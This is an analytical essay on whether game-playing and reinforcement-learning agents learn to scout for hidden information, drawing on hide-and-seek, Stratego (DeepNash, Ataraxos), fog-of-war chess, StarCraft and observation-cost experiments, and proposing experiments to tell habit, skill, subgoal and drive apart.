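"Object counting" tested memory for hidden objects most directly. The agent, fixed in place, watched six boxes move left or right until they disappeared behind walls. Long afterwards, a small added network had to work out from the agent's memory how many had gone each way. The researchers did not train the agent itself any further for this test. Hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the agents trained on counts.

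The results also changed during training. On lock and return, agents from the sixth stage did 20% better than agents from the first. On object counting, agents from the first stage did much better than all the others, and the ability then disappeared. Perhaps remembering where moving things went is most useful while the game consists of running and chasing, and less so once the hiders sit in a fort, but Baker and colleagues did not test that explanation. Still, the loss suggests that training preserved memory for hidden things only as far as it served the current strategy.

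Baker and colleagues cautioned that none of these differences was drastic. They suspected that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse easily. Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that it was unclear whether the agents organised their knowledge in a humanlike way, even though their behaviour looked humanlike.

### Hiders that watch the seeker

A separate experiment, *Visual Hide and Seek* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2019), did measure whether hiders look at seekers. Chen and colleagues trained a hider that saw only a first-person image with a 120-degree field of view. It earned 0.001 for each step it survived and lost 1 if the seeker caught it. The seeker followed a script that made it chase the hider when the hider was in view, go to the hider's last known position after losing sight of it, and otherwise patrol fixed points. Chen and colleagues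 varied the hider's speed, and in some versions they also added a reward of 0.001 for each step the hider was out of the seeker's view and an equal penalty for each step it was in view. No version rewarded the hider for seeing the seeker.

The researchers ran each trained hider for 50,000 steps and recorded whether it could see the seeker and whether the seeker could see it. The last column below shows how accurately a simple classifier could tell from the hider network's internal activity whether the seeker could see the hider. The result for an untrained network is in brackets.

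| Hider | Reward for staying unseen | Typical behaviour | Games survived | Accuracy on its own visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | Turns away from the seeker and runs | 45% | 75% (64%) |
| Slower | No | Stays where neither can see the other, near an obstacle | 1% | 81% (69%) |
| Faster | No | Approaches while facing the seeker, then runs away | 34% | 78% (60%) |
| Faster | Yes | Watches the seeker from behind | 33% | 63% (60%) |

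The faster hider without the extra reward came closest to unrewarded scouting in either hide-and-seek experiment. Of all the versions, it was the most likely to move from a position where neither agent could see the other to one where both could. It gave up safety to bring the seeker into view, even though it was rewarded only for surviving. Chen and colleagues suggest that it could take this risk because it was fast enough to escape when the seeker came close. The basic hider had a smaller speed advantage, moving at 2 units per second against the seeker's 1.5, and did not learn to watch.

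The faster hider that earned a reward for staying unseen looks even more like a scout, because it watched without exposing itself. But that reward may explain its position even if watching had no value, since the area behind the seeker is a good place to avoid being seen. This explanation does not apply to the hider that approached in full view.

It is still unclear whether watching helped. The faster hider survived slightly longer on average than the basic one, 526 steps against 500, but it survived fewer complete games. With about 100 test games for each, neither difference is convincing. The hider also had no memory, so it had to keep the seeker in view to react to it. It could only learn a fixed response to an image with no seeker in it, whereas a human player might look around after remembering that they had lost track of the seeker some time ago.

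The classifier results are a further reason for caution about the hider that watched from behind. The classifier predicted whether the seeker could see this hider barely better from its trained network than from an untrained one. But it reached 95% for a hider of ordinary speed that faced a seeker that moved randomly and got no reward for staying unseen. Chen and colleagues tested only one part of each network with a simple classifier, so the information may have been present in another form. Still, a hider can apparently stay behind a seeker and watch it without a clear internal record of whether the seeker can see it.

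## Stratego and fog-of-war chess: giving up pieces for information

AlphaStar may have copied its scouting from human replays, and the seekers in hide-and-seek were rewarded for seeing. By contrast, programs that neither imitate human play nor receive a reward for gathering information have beaten the best human players at both Stratego and fog-of-war chess. In both games, players often have to risk a piece to learn something. DeepMind's DeepNash was the first program to play Stratego at the level of human experts, as Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) reported in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. A stronger program, Ataraxos, followed in 2025.

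### What an attack reveals and risks

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board. The opponent sees where the pieces stand but not what they are. Most pieces have a rank, from the Spy (1) and the eight Scouts (2) up to the General (9) and the Marshal (10). Each side also has six Bombs and a Flag, none of which can move, and the player who captures the enemy Flag wins. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see both ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board. If the ranks are equal, both pieces leave. A Bomb defeats any attacker except a Miner (3), and the Spy defeats the Marshal if the Spy attacks.

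A player can work out the odds of attacking an enemy piece chosen at random at the start of the game:

| Attacker | Attacker survives | Both leave the board | Attacker is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout (2) | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Major (7) | 67.5% | 7.5% | 25% |
| Marshal (10) | 82.5% | 2.5% | 15% |

Real players don't place their pieces at random, so these figures are only a guide. They do show that attacking with a Scout mostly means giving up the piece for information, while attacking with a Major can be worthwhile for the material alone.

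When one piece survives a Stratego battle, the loser learns the rank of an enemy piece still in play, while the winner learns the rank of a piece that is gone. A player who keeps losing battles therefore falls behind in pieces but gets ahead in information, and the position alone doesn't show whether the player intended this or was unlucky.

Players also reveal information about their pieces by moving them, even without a fight. A piece that has moved cannot be a Bomb or the Flag, and one that moves several squares at once must be a Scout. Players need to hide their own pieces' ranks as much as they need to discover their opponent's.

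### How DeepNash learned

DeepNash started from random play and learned from about 5.5 billion games against itself, with no human games. One network learned both to arrange the pieces and to move them. Training repeated three steps:

1. Choose a reference policy and adjust the reward. A player loses a little for choosing a move that its current policy makes more likely than the reference policy does, and gains a little when the opponent does so.
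2. Play games under this adjusted reward, and make moves that do better than average more likely, until the policy settles down.
3. Make the settled policy the new reference, and start again.

In simple games, this process provably reaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. In Stratego, Perolat and colleagues could only show that it worked well in practice. The adjusted reward for player i's own move a, after observation o, is:

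r = rᵢ − 0.2 × log( π(a | o) / π_ref(a | o) )

Here rᵢ is the reward from the game itself, π is the current policy and π_ref is the reference policy. The formula includes no reward for revealing an enemy piece or hiding one's own. The extra term resembles AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play, but DeepNash's reference is its own earlier policy, so the term doesn't introduce human habits. It also shrinks towards zero as the reference approaches the current policy.

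The designers did give the network the probability of each rank for every piece on the board, based only on the rules and what earlier moves and battles had revealed. This included the network's own pieces, so it had a direct record of what its opponent could know about them.

The researchers later added some human knowledge to DeepNash. Vincent de Boer, a co-author and former world champion, looked for weaknesses in successive versions, and the team wrote rules by hand for games against people. One rule assumes that a Spy would always attack a known Marshal if it could, so a piece that passes up the chance is not the Spy. According to Perolat and colleagues, this rule mostly helped DeepNash keep track of what its human opponents knew, and so avoid inconsistent bluffs. Its bluffing against people was therefore only partly learned.

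### Behind in pieces, ahead in knowledge

The best-known example comes from a game on Gravon, a website where people play Stratego. DeepNash had lost a Major and a Colonel (rank 8), while its opponent still had every piece ranked 7 or higher. But the opponent's Marshal, General, one Colonel and two Majors had been revealed. None of DeepNash's remaining pieces had been revealed, and only two had moved. Its network valued the position at 0.403, or about a 70% chance of winning, and DeepNash won.

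This shows that training on game results can produce a network that predicts a good result even when it is behind in pieces. Perolat and colleagues credit the difference in information, which is plausible, although the placement of the pieces could also have contributed. Hiding the enemy ranks again on the same board and measuring how far the prediction fell would have tested this, but they don't report doing so.

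It is unclear whether DeepNash gave up the two pieces in order to learn. The research paper says only that DeepNash "lost" them. DeepMind's article for general readers, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022), says that it "sacrificed" them and so located the enemy's strongest pieces. Neither account gives the odds DeepNash faced when it lost them. If it attacked with the Major because it would probably win the fight, the information was incidental. A convincing sacrifice would be an attack that DeepNash expected to lose but chose over a safe move because of what it would reveal.

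In a second position, DeepNash could have captured a Captain (rank 6) with its General, but its policy gave the capture no probability and split its choice among three other moves. Perolat and colleagues think it was probably protecting the General's identity. An opponent who knows where the General is can keep weaker pieces away from it and hunt it with the Marshal. If this reading is right, DeepNash passed up a capture to hide information from its opponent, which is the reverse of scouting. It could also have avoided the capture because the General would have been in danger on its new square.

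DeepNash also made moves that misled opponents. In one game, it chased a known Colonel with an unrevealed Scout, as a player might do with a Marshal. The human opponent tried to ambush the supposed Marshal with the Spy, and lost the Spy to the Scout. In another game, DeepNash moved its Marshal so openly that the opponent took it for a weaker piece, attacked it with a Colonel and lost the Colonel. Bluffs work against opponents who infer a piece's rank from its moves, so self-play can reward bluffing once the agent's copies have learned to make such inferences.

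Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "deception" because a human observer would naturally describe the play that way. They chose these positions to illustrate the agent's abilities and did not count how often DeepNash attacked at bad odds, refused a capture or bluffed. A weak piece that moved towards a strong one for no reason would sometimes look like a bluff.

DeepNash won 42 of its 50 ranked games on Gravon in April 2022 and reached third place in the site's all-time ranking. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) consider this weaker evidence of DeepNash's strength than it seems. Most strong players had left the site by then, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. Sokota and colleagues developed the competing program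 Ataraxos, but DeepNash's later record supports their view. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

### Ataraxos

Ataraxos also learned without human games, from a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It played about 163 million games against itself, roughly a thirtieth of DeepNash's total. One network learned to arrange the pieces and another to move them. Sokota and colleagues then trained a third, the belief network, to predict the ranks of the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. Self-play makes this easy because the program has a record of both sides' pieces.

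Before each move in a real game, Ataraxos uses the belief network to generate possible arrangements of the hidden pieces. It plays out each candidate move in those arrangements, with the move network choosing for both sides. In its main match, it simulated 1,000 continuations of 40 turns each and averaged the results it predicted at the end of each. It then shifted its policy moderately towards the moves that did best.

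This search can favour an attack that reveals a rank even though it has no term for information. The move network's input includes only what a player would see, so in each simulated game its next moves depend on the rank the attack has just revealed. If these moves lead to better positions, the average for the attack rises. The network's prediction at the end can also reflect information the player has not used yet.

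Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played 20 games against Ataraxos in July 2025, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, even though Niemeijer could look for weaknesses from game to game and knew that it would not adapt to him. At that year's world championship, it won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

Sokota and colleagues collected players' comments on the agent's style. Several concern information, but none directly describes giving up pieces to get it. Players found the agent's pieces harder to identify from their movements than those of human opponents. The agent used some common bluffs less than people do, but tried others that people consider too risky. It was also unusually good at playing when it knew less than its opponent, so superhuman Stratego doesn't necessarily depend on giving up more pieces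 for information than people do.

The comment most relevant to scouting is that Ataraxos kept its Scouts longer than human players do. It may have been saving these low-value pieces to attack later, when each rank they revealed would be more informative. But Scouts can also move more freely on an emptier board, so they could be worth keeping for their mobility alone.

Training encouraged unpredictability directly to some extent, as well as rewarding wins. The network that arranged the pieces received a bonus for varied arrangements, and another term in the training objective pushed the move network towards choosing a piece at random. The designers weakened both terms as training went on, but they may have contributed to the arrangements and movements that people found hard to read.

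One of Sokota and colleagues' tests shows how much good guesses about hidden pieces can improve play. The ratings use Elo, a scale on which a lead of 70 points means an expected score of about 60%:

| Version of Ataraxos | Rating |
|---|---|
| Move network alone, without search | 2095 |
| Search with guesses based on random play | 2148 |
| Search with the trained belief network | 2218 |

The trained belief network added about 70 points, although the margins of error of the two versions that use search overlap slightly. The network bases its guesses on the opponent's moves and does not need to lose a piece to make them, so the test measures the value of inference rather than scouting.

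The online archive *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* contains all 20 games of the match. A researcher could count how often each side attacked an unknown piece at bad odds and check whether the information affected later moves. Sokota and colleagues have also published their code, so anyone can generate thousands more games. DeepMind told them that DeepNash's code no longer works, so DeepNash is not available for such a study.

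### A fog-of-war game with no shaped reward

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a newer agent that plays a game closer to StarCraft. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, two players spread armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Each player sees only the squares they own and the squares next to them. The agent trained without human games, and its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

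Unlike AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, this meets the conditions for a clean example. However, Straka and colleagues did not measure scouting, so evidence about behaviour is again missing. A player has to find the enemy general to win, and every captured square reveals its surroundings and adds to later production. An agent that only expanded would therefore uncover much of the map by accident. It can also see each player's total army and territory on a public scoreboard without scouting.

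The researchers had to make the search easier at first. When the two generals started at their normal distance, at least 17 steps apart, an untrained agent almost never captured one, so it rarely got a useful reward. The researchers began with the generals 2 to 6 squares apart and increased the distance in stages. This let the agent learn what to do when it reached the enemy general before it had to look for one far away.

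Straka and colleagues also found that one small part of the network tracked where the hidden general might be. After the agent met enemy forces but before it saw the general, this part pointed to the correct block of nine squares on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. They caution that this does not show that the agent used the estimate to choose its moves.

### Fog-of-war chess and planning at play time

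In fog-of-war chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces could move to. A player wins by capturing the enemy king, and players aren't told when they are in check, so a hidden queen can end the game unexpectedly. Moving a piece forward may reveal more of the board, but an enemy the player can't see may capture that piece.

Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, present Obscuro, which beat the game's top-ranked human player by 16 games to 4. It doesn't train a policy at all. Its play comes from a search that it runs before each move:

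1. It lists every position consistent with what it has seen. In a sample of 1,000 games there were 17,264 on average.
2. It selects a few hundred of them and builds a tree of possible continuations, keeping part of the tree from its previous move.
3. It repeatedly improves both players' strategies within the tree and extends the branches that matter most.
4. When time runs out, it chooses a move, sometimes at random from up to three good ones.

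The search can favor scouting moves because it must use the same strategy in all positions that its player can't tell apart, but can use a different move in each once an observation separates them. In an invented example, Black's queen is equally likely to be on the left or the right. On a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, White gains 0.6 by attacking on the side away from the queen and loses 0.6 by attacking on the other, so an immediate attack is worth 0 on average. A knight move that reveals which side the queen is on but weakens White's position by 0.1 is worth 0.5, provided that Black can't use the delay. The search would therefore choose the knight move even without a reward for seeing the queen.

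A simpler program might solve each position separately, as if White could see the queen, and then average the results. It would value attacking at once at 0.6, because White attacks on the correct side in each separate solution, and it would calculate no benefit from the knight move.

Obscuro has the same problem to a lesser degree. It uses Stockfish 14, an engine for ordinary chess, to evaluate positions at the ends of its search tree. Stockfish evaluates them as if both players could see the whole board. Obscuro can therefore value information that becomes useful within the tree, which was 10.7 single moves deep on average with five seconds per turn, but not information that becomes useful only later.

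One test version judged positions by the difference in material and the number of squares each side could see, instead of using Stockfish. The normal version scored 81.9% against it. But the test version also lacked almost all of Stockfish's chess knowledge, so this result does not show that a visibility bonus is harmful. Adding the bonus to Stockfish's evaluation would have been a better test.

Zhang and Sandholm explain several of Obscuro's moves in detail, but their examples concern the opponent's ignorance rather than Obscuro's own. In one, Obscuro takes a defended piece with a bishop, and Black can't safely recapture because it cannot see whether a queen protects the bishop. In another, Obscuro sacrifices a rook to draw the enemy king forward. The sacrifice gains it no information, but sets up a bishop check from one of two squares, chosen at random, that wins immediately half the time.

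Randomness also protects a player from being scouted. An opponent who knew a player's fixed strategy could work out where the player's pieces were without seeing them, and would in effect be playing ordinary chess. Obscuro therefore varies even its first move. As White, it opens with the queen's pawn in 66% of games and the pawn beside it in 30%.

The closest thing to a measurement of scouting is the number of positions that remain possible. Zhang and Sandholm describe a type of position in which a player would have to consider about two billion possibilities, far above the average of 17,264. They say such numbers almost never arise in practice because both sides try to obtain information. But ordinary moves and captures also reveal a lot, and a constructed extreme is not a fair comparison. A more useful test would compare Obscuro with a similar program that ignores what it might learn, measuring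 how many possibilities each one's moves eliminate and how much material it loses in doing so.

### Planned and learned scouting

Any scouting by Obscuro comes from planning during play rather than from a learned habit. The engine it relies on was made for a game with no hidden information, so any reason to scout must come from the current search. If only one position were possible, scouting would have no value in that search, and Obscuro would stop doing it at once. A trained policy such as DeepNash's might keep attacking pieces whose ranks it already knew, if training had never taught it to treat them differently from unknown pieces.

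Ataraxos combines a learned network with search, and the network's results without search show how much it learned. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, the network alone won 50-game series against three of the world's top four players. It beat Niemeijer by 26 games to 21, with 3 draws, and the version with search then beat him by 31 to 14, with 5 draws. Sokota and colleagues compared only the match results. Running both versions on the same positions would show whether search adds attacks on unknown pieces or mainly improves other moves.

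## Experiments that change the price, the use or the reward of information

An experimenter can test why an agent scouts, which recorded games rarely show, by changing one condition, retraining the agent and counting how often it scouts. If scouting is a means to winning, agents should do it less when the price of information rises, stop when the information can't change a decision, and do it more when their opponents vary. Researchers have tested the effects of price and usefulness on small agents. With StarCraft agents, they have mostly changed the training, by adding rules or a reward for scouting.

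### Agents that pay to look

An early example of a network learning where to look came from image recognition. In 2014, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues built the recurrent attention model, which saw a picture through a series of small glimpses and chose where to look next. It learned to choose from a reward for recognising the picture correctly. The number of glimpses was fixed, so the network never had to decide whether another one was worthwhile.

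In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to maximise the task reward minus a penalty for its observations. It learned about as fast as an ordinary agent that observed everything. In *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues (2021) then tested penalties of several sizes. At each step, their agents chose an action and whether to look at the result. An agent that didn't look received its last observation again, with a flag marking it as out of date.

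In one task, Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and gets a reward of 1 for each of up to 200 steps. When there was no penalty for looking, the agent looked on every step. When each look reduced the reward by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, it looked on every second step, and its total reward was about 190, 180 or 170, respectively. Looking on every step would have given it 180, 160 or 140.

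The agent looked less once each look carried a penalty, but tripling the penalty did not reduce its looking further. This agent had no memory and could go only one step without a fresh observation. Each additional look it skipped would have avoided a penalty of at most 0.3 but risked dropping the pole, which ends the game and all further reward. An agent with a memory needed only a few looks per game at a penalty of 0.3, because it could keep track of the pole between them. How much an agent looks therefore depends on what it can work out without looking, as well as on the penalty.

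The agent also timed its looks differently in each task. In Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft, it looked on every step early on, then on every second step, and hardly at all just before landing. In Acrobot, where it swings a jointed arm above a line, it looked more often towards the end. Bellinger and colleagues suggest that the agent needs to learn at the start of Lunar Lander how each game differs, and needs more precise control near the end of Acrobot.

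*Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn, 2023) rewarded agents for not looking. On Cartpole, each step earned 1 if the agent looked and 1.1 if it didn't. One of the agents tested could have gone without looking at all, but it still looked on 73% of steps. On Acrobot, where looking also reduced the immediate reward, it looked on about half of steps. The agents' only reason to look was that it helped them balance the pole or swing the arm.

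All of these agents could look by choosing a single option, and they immediately received a complete, accurate observation. A StarCraft agent, however, has to find a sequence of actions that takes a worker across the map. The experiments show that agents can learn through ordinary training to weigh information against what they give up to get it, but they don't show whether agents can discover a long scouting trip this way.

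### Information that is useless

In *To Measure or Not*, Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis (2025) tested whether agents would stop paying for useless information. They trained an agent to fertilise winter wheat in a farming simulation. Each week, the agent chose how much nitrogen to apply and which of six readings to buy. Five readings described the crop or soil, and the sixth was a random number. The reward was the growth in yield, in kilograms of wheat, minus the costs of fertilising and buying readings.

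Baja and colleagues trained agents at four price levels, with ten runs each, and tested them on years of weather that they had not trained on. The agents could buy each reading up to 47 times a year:

| Price per reading, in kg of wheat | Average purchases of each useful reading per year | Purchases of the random number per year | Median yield, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 24.0 | 23.5 | 7.86 |
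| 10 for each | 1.9 | 1.0 | 7.59 |
| Realistic, from 5 to 25 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 7.46 |
| 60 for each | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.63 |

When readings were free, the agents took the random number as often as the other readings, in about half of all weeks, since they had no reason to avoid it. When looking is free, how often an agent looks is therefore weak evidence of why it looks. The same is true of a game-playing agent's camera movements if they use almost no resources.

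When every reading cost 10, the agents bought the random number least often, but still about half as often as the average useful reading. The difference was clearer at realistic prices. The agents bought leaf area and soil moisture, which cost 5 each, about five times a year, but bought the random number, which cost 10, only once every five years. Some of that difference comes from the price, but they bought the crop's total nitrogen uptake three times as often as the random number even though it cost twice as much. They rarely bought either of these two, and how often they did varied a lot between runs and years, so this is only moderately good evidence that the agents recognised useless information.

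At realistic prices, the agents spent about 77 kg of wheat per hectare on readings each year. Their median yield was 250 kg higher than that of agents trained without any crop or soil readings, though yields varied much more than this from year to year. At a price of 60, they almost stopped buying readings, and their median yield was 6.63 tonnes, against 7.21 for agents that never had the option. An ideal learner would have ignored the expensive readings and done equally well. The gap could be chance, but learning when to buy readings may also have made it harder to learn when to fertilise.

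### A language model learns when to stop looking

The same trade-off appears in much larger agents. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on simulated tasks such as managing stock, planning deliveries and negotiating. The model could use some of its turns to uncover hidden facts, such as demand for a product. It received one score at the end, based only on the result.

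In a task outside its training set, the model could pay to inspect options before choosing one. Before training, it found the best option early in one example but still inspected all 14. It paid 134 for the inspections, chose an option worth about 93 and scored 0. After training, it stopped at eight inspections, paid 27, chose the same option and scored 0.799. In another task, the untrained model wrote that it needed to check the items, but checked only four of eight before committing. The trained model checked all eight and got a perfect score.

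Training reduced looking in one example and increased it in the other, and the result improved in both. But Shen and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and did not report how often the model looked overall. Its average score on tasks with paid inspections rose only from 0.310 to 0.376. The model had also already learned from text, and it could state that it needed information before this training taught it to act on that need.

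The researchers also gave the model five kinds of task with all the numbers revealed at the start. Training raised its average score from 0.231 to 0.875 in this version, and from 0.204 to 0.815 when it had to find the numbers itself. Most of its improvement came from acting better over many turns, since it improved about as much when there was nothing to find out.

### StarCraft agents with rules for scouting

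Before AlphaStar, some designers avoided the problem of learning to scout by removing the fog during training. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2018) did this in *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, then added a separate scouting module for games with fog. The module sent Overlords, slow flying Zerg units, to preset places and estimated what the enemy had. The team left learned scouting for future work.

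Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained the Zerg agent in *TStarBot-X* much as AlphaStar was trained, first on human replays and then in a league, but with far less computing power. They rewarded it for winning and, in some games, for following a human build. When opponents used Lurkers, which attack from underground, the main agent built more Overseers, flying units that can detect them. This looks like a learned response to hidden information.

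However, Han and colleagues had written a rule for this case. When the main agent saw a Lurker during training, an extra term pushed it towards making an Overseer. When it saw flying enemies, another rule encouraged it to prepare to build Hydralisks, which can shoot at aircraft. The agent did build many Hydralisks against flying Mutalisks. Han and colleagues added such rules because the agents otherwise took a long time to discover simple facts about the game. In week-long comparisons, the rules made these responses more common but improved the agents' strength only slightly.

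The main agent also changed its army in ways that no rule covered. It built more Zerglings and Banelings when its opponent attacked early with those units. It may have recognised the attack, but these games may also have ended before either side could build anything more expensive.

The Overseer response begins after the agent has seen a Lurker, so even if it were fully learned, it would concern only the use of information. The closest thing to evidence that the agent seeks information is a comment from a Grandmaster, a player in the game's top rank, that it "locates its Overlords perfectly". Well-placed Overlords make good lookouts, but Zerg players have to build them anyway to support a larger army, and the agent could have copied the positions from its 309,571 human replays.

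### A reward for scouting

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) rewarded scouting directly in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. They thought this was necessary because AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively in its published replays, which agrees with the expert observers described earlier. They noted that human players had beaten AlphaStar easily with unusual strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds cannons close to the enemy base.

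The researchers first trained a separate network on 120,938 human replays to predict what the opponent had behind the fog. It predicted the number of each kind of unit and building, which technologies the opponent was researching, and whether important buildings were outside the opponent's base. During the agent's training, they compared these predictions with the truth to calculate an error:

H(t) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log Pᵢ

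Here yᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 otherwise, and Pᵢ is the probability the network gave to answer i. Every 30 seconds, the agent earned a reward equal to the error at the start of that period minus the lowest error during it. Suppose the network gives a 20% chance to a building that exists, and the chance rises to 90% after the agent sends a scout. The error falls from 1.61 to 0.11, and the agent earns 1.50.

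The agent received no penalty when its prediction error rose, because predictions get worse as a game becomes more complicated. It could therefore earn the reward repeatedly by letting its information go out of date and looking again. It also earned the reward for improving any prediction, even one that made no difference to its next move.

To test the change, Huang and colleagues trained their own copy of AlphaStar for five days, with and without it, and played both versions against four opponents with fixed strategies:

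| Opponent's strategy | Win rate without the change | Win rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Void Rays, which are flying units | 54% | 60% |
| Invisible units from a hidden building | 50% | 56% |
| Stalkers that can teleport | 22% | 52% |
| Disruptors, which fire explosive energy balls | 48% | 58% |

The agent with the change also varied its first important building more from opponent to opponent. But the change included both a scouting reward and a new input, the prediction network's summary of the opponent. The reward may have made the agent look more, or the summary may have helped it use what it already saw. The win rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

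A second test came closer to measuring scouting. The two versions played each other 2,000 times, each following randomly chosen human builds, and the researchers recorded how long each took to discover a new enemy building. The version with the change was much faster. It may have scouted more often, chosen better times and places to scout, or seen the buildings while attacking. Huang and colleagues did not count scouting trips, so the change's effect on how often the agent scouted is unknown.

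### Was scouting absent without the reward?

In these experiments, agents seem to have scouted even without the scouting reward, though weakly. The version without it still discovered enemy buildings, but later, and won about half of its games against three of the four opponents. In the sign-reading task of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, agents trained only on the final reward never learned to look.

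Scouting might also have appeared with more training. At the speed Huang and colleagues report, five days of training comes to about 4.8 billion steps, compared with about 190 billion for AlphaStar's main agent. But AlphaStar's scouting was still weak after that many steps, so too little training can't fully explain the lack of scouting.

AlphaStar's opponents may have given it too little reason to scout, since a reward for winning will do little to encourage scouting if few opponents punish a player for not looking. When Huang and colleagues trained their copy of AlphaStar for ten days, the agents that were supposed to exploit the main agent's weaknesses gradually got worse at it. Han and colleagues copied AlphaStar's method with less computing power and saw an even narrower league. Within a few days, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few kinds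 of unit.

Both teams then made their leagues more varied. Han and colleagues started some exploiting agents from networks trained on particular human strategies, and Huang and colleagues assigned theirs particular builds to follow. Both teams found that their main agent became stronger. Huang and colleagues also tested the new opponents without the scouting reward, which is close to testing whether variety encourages scouting. But neither team compared how much its main agents scouted in the narrow and varied leagues.

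### Language models as strategy players

Language models now play similar games without any training on them, but their scouting often has an obvious source. In the StarCraft II part of *DSGBench* (2025), the designers include scouting among the ready-made actions they give the model. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) describes a model that scouted its opponent, found weaknesses and responded by building more soldiers and improving their equipment. This example comes from one game, and the paper does not report how often scouting led to such a change.

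In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played 54 matches of a strategy game with fog of war. They built 251 reconnaissance drones, more than any other unit except tanks. But their instructions included "Scout with a drone early", and the rules required them to find the enemy base before they could launch a nuclear missile, which was the usual way to win. Ricci later removed the advice but did not repeat the matches.

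A late version of the rules gave a better test of whether the models scouted for more than the enemy's location. It warned a player of an incoming launch if that player could currently see the enemy's missile silo. The warning never appeared in the two matches with this rule, so the losers had not kept watch on the silo used to defeat them. Two matches are too few to establish a pattern.

### The missing experiment

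The most useful test on a large agent would vary only its opponents. Researchers could train a StarCraft agent in two settings, keeping the network, rewards and amount of training the same. In one, every opponent would follow a single strategy. In the other, opponents would choose among many strategies with equal probability, and their average strength would be about the same as in the first setting. Huang and colleagues have already trained fixed-strategy opponents for their tests, and Han and colleagues have published their code and trained networks, so researchers could build on this work.

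Ideally, neither agent would learn from human replays. If that makes training too difficult, both could start from the same network trained to imitate human play. Their later training would omit AlphaStar's continuing penalty for departing from human play, because that penalty could preserve a copied scouting habit in both settings.

After training, both agents should play the same new opponents. Besides the counts suggested earlier for AlphaStar's replays, the researchers would record how often units returned to the enemy base, how much mining time and how many units each agent lost on these trips, and whether the trips had another purpose, such as an attack.

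With 1,000 test games per agent, a difference of about 4.5 percentage points in scouting rate would be unlikely to arise by chance. But two agents can differ because of luck in training, so each setting would need several training runs. Some scouting would probably remain even against a single strategy, since the agent would still need to know where the enemy's army was.

The test would be more informative if researchers trained agents against different shares of rushing opponents, from none to all, with several mixtures in between. In the invented StarCraft case, scouting was worthwhile only when between 4% and about 87% of opponents rushed. If agents scout because it helps them win, they should scout most somewhere in the middle and rarely at either end. A copied habit or a general tendency to seek novelty would probably not produce this pattern.

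To test whether scouting depends on its usefulness, another version would keep the varied opponents but tell the agent the opponent's strategy at the start of each game. Most scouting should then disappear after training. To test the effect of a penalty, a further version would take some minerals from the agent whenever one of its workers entered the enemy's half of the map. The Cartpole results suggest trying a wide range of penalties, because an agent may keep looking just as often until the penalty is large enough to make it stop.

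## Whether the agent has a goal of finding out or only the skill

Retraining agents under different conditions can show whether a reward supports scouting, but it reveals less about what any one agent has learned. Two agents could have the same rewards and scout equally often, even if one sends out a worker at the same moment in every game and the other keeps track of what information it lacks. A researcher can tell them apart only by changing the game without retraining the agents, or by looking inside their networks.

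### Four readings of the same behaviour

An agent that scouts may simply have a fixed habit of sending a worker across the map at a certain minute of the game, regardless of what it knows about the opponent.

The agent may have only the skill of scouting, without a goal of gaining information. In that case, training has made scouting likely in situations where it led to wins, such as when the enemy base has been out of sight for a while, and unlikely elsewhere. The network can scout at these times without representing the purpose of scouting.

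If the agent represents finding out as a subgoal, some activity in its network must stand for something like "find out whether the enemy has a hidden building". The network must also use that activity to choose between ways of getting the answer, such as sending a worker, flying over the base or attacking it.

An agent with a drive to find out would seek information even when it made no difference to the result, as people often do out of curiosity.

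The four readings predict different behaviour when the game changes and the network stays the same:

| Reading | The usual path is blocked | The agent already knows the opponent's build | The build is hidden, but knowing it can't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | Tries the usual trip anyway | Scouts | Scouts |
| Skill | Adapts if training included similar cases | Stops if training included similar cases | Stops if training included similar cases |
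| Represented subgoal | Looks for another way to find out | Stops | Stops, if the network can tell that knowing won't help |
| Drive | Looks for another way to find out | Stops | Scouts |

An agent with a drive to gather information stops scouting once there is nothing left to find out, whereas an agent that scouts from habit does so regardless of what it knows. The skill is the hardest to identify, because with enough variety in training it could produce the same behavior as a represented subgoal in every game that a researcher thinks to try. Only evidence from inside the network could then distinguish the two.

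### The devaluation test

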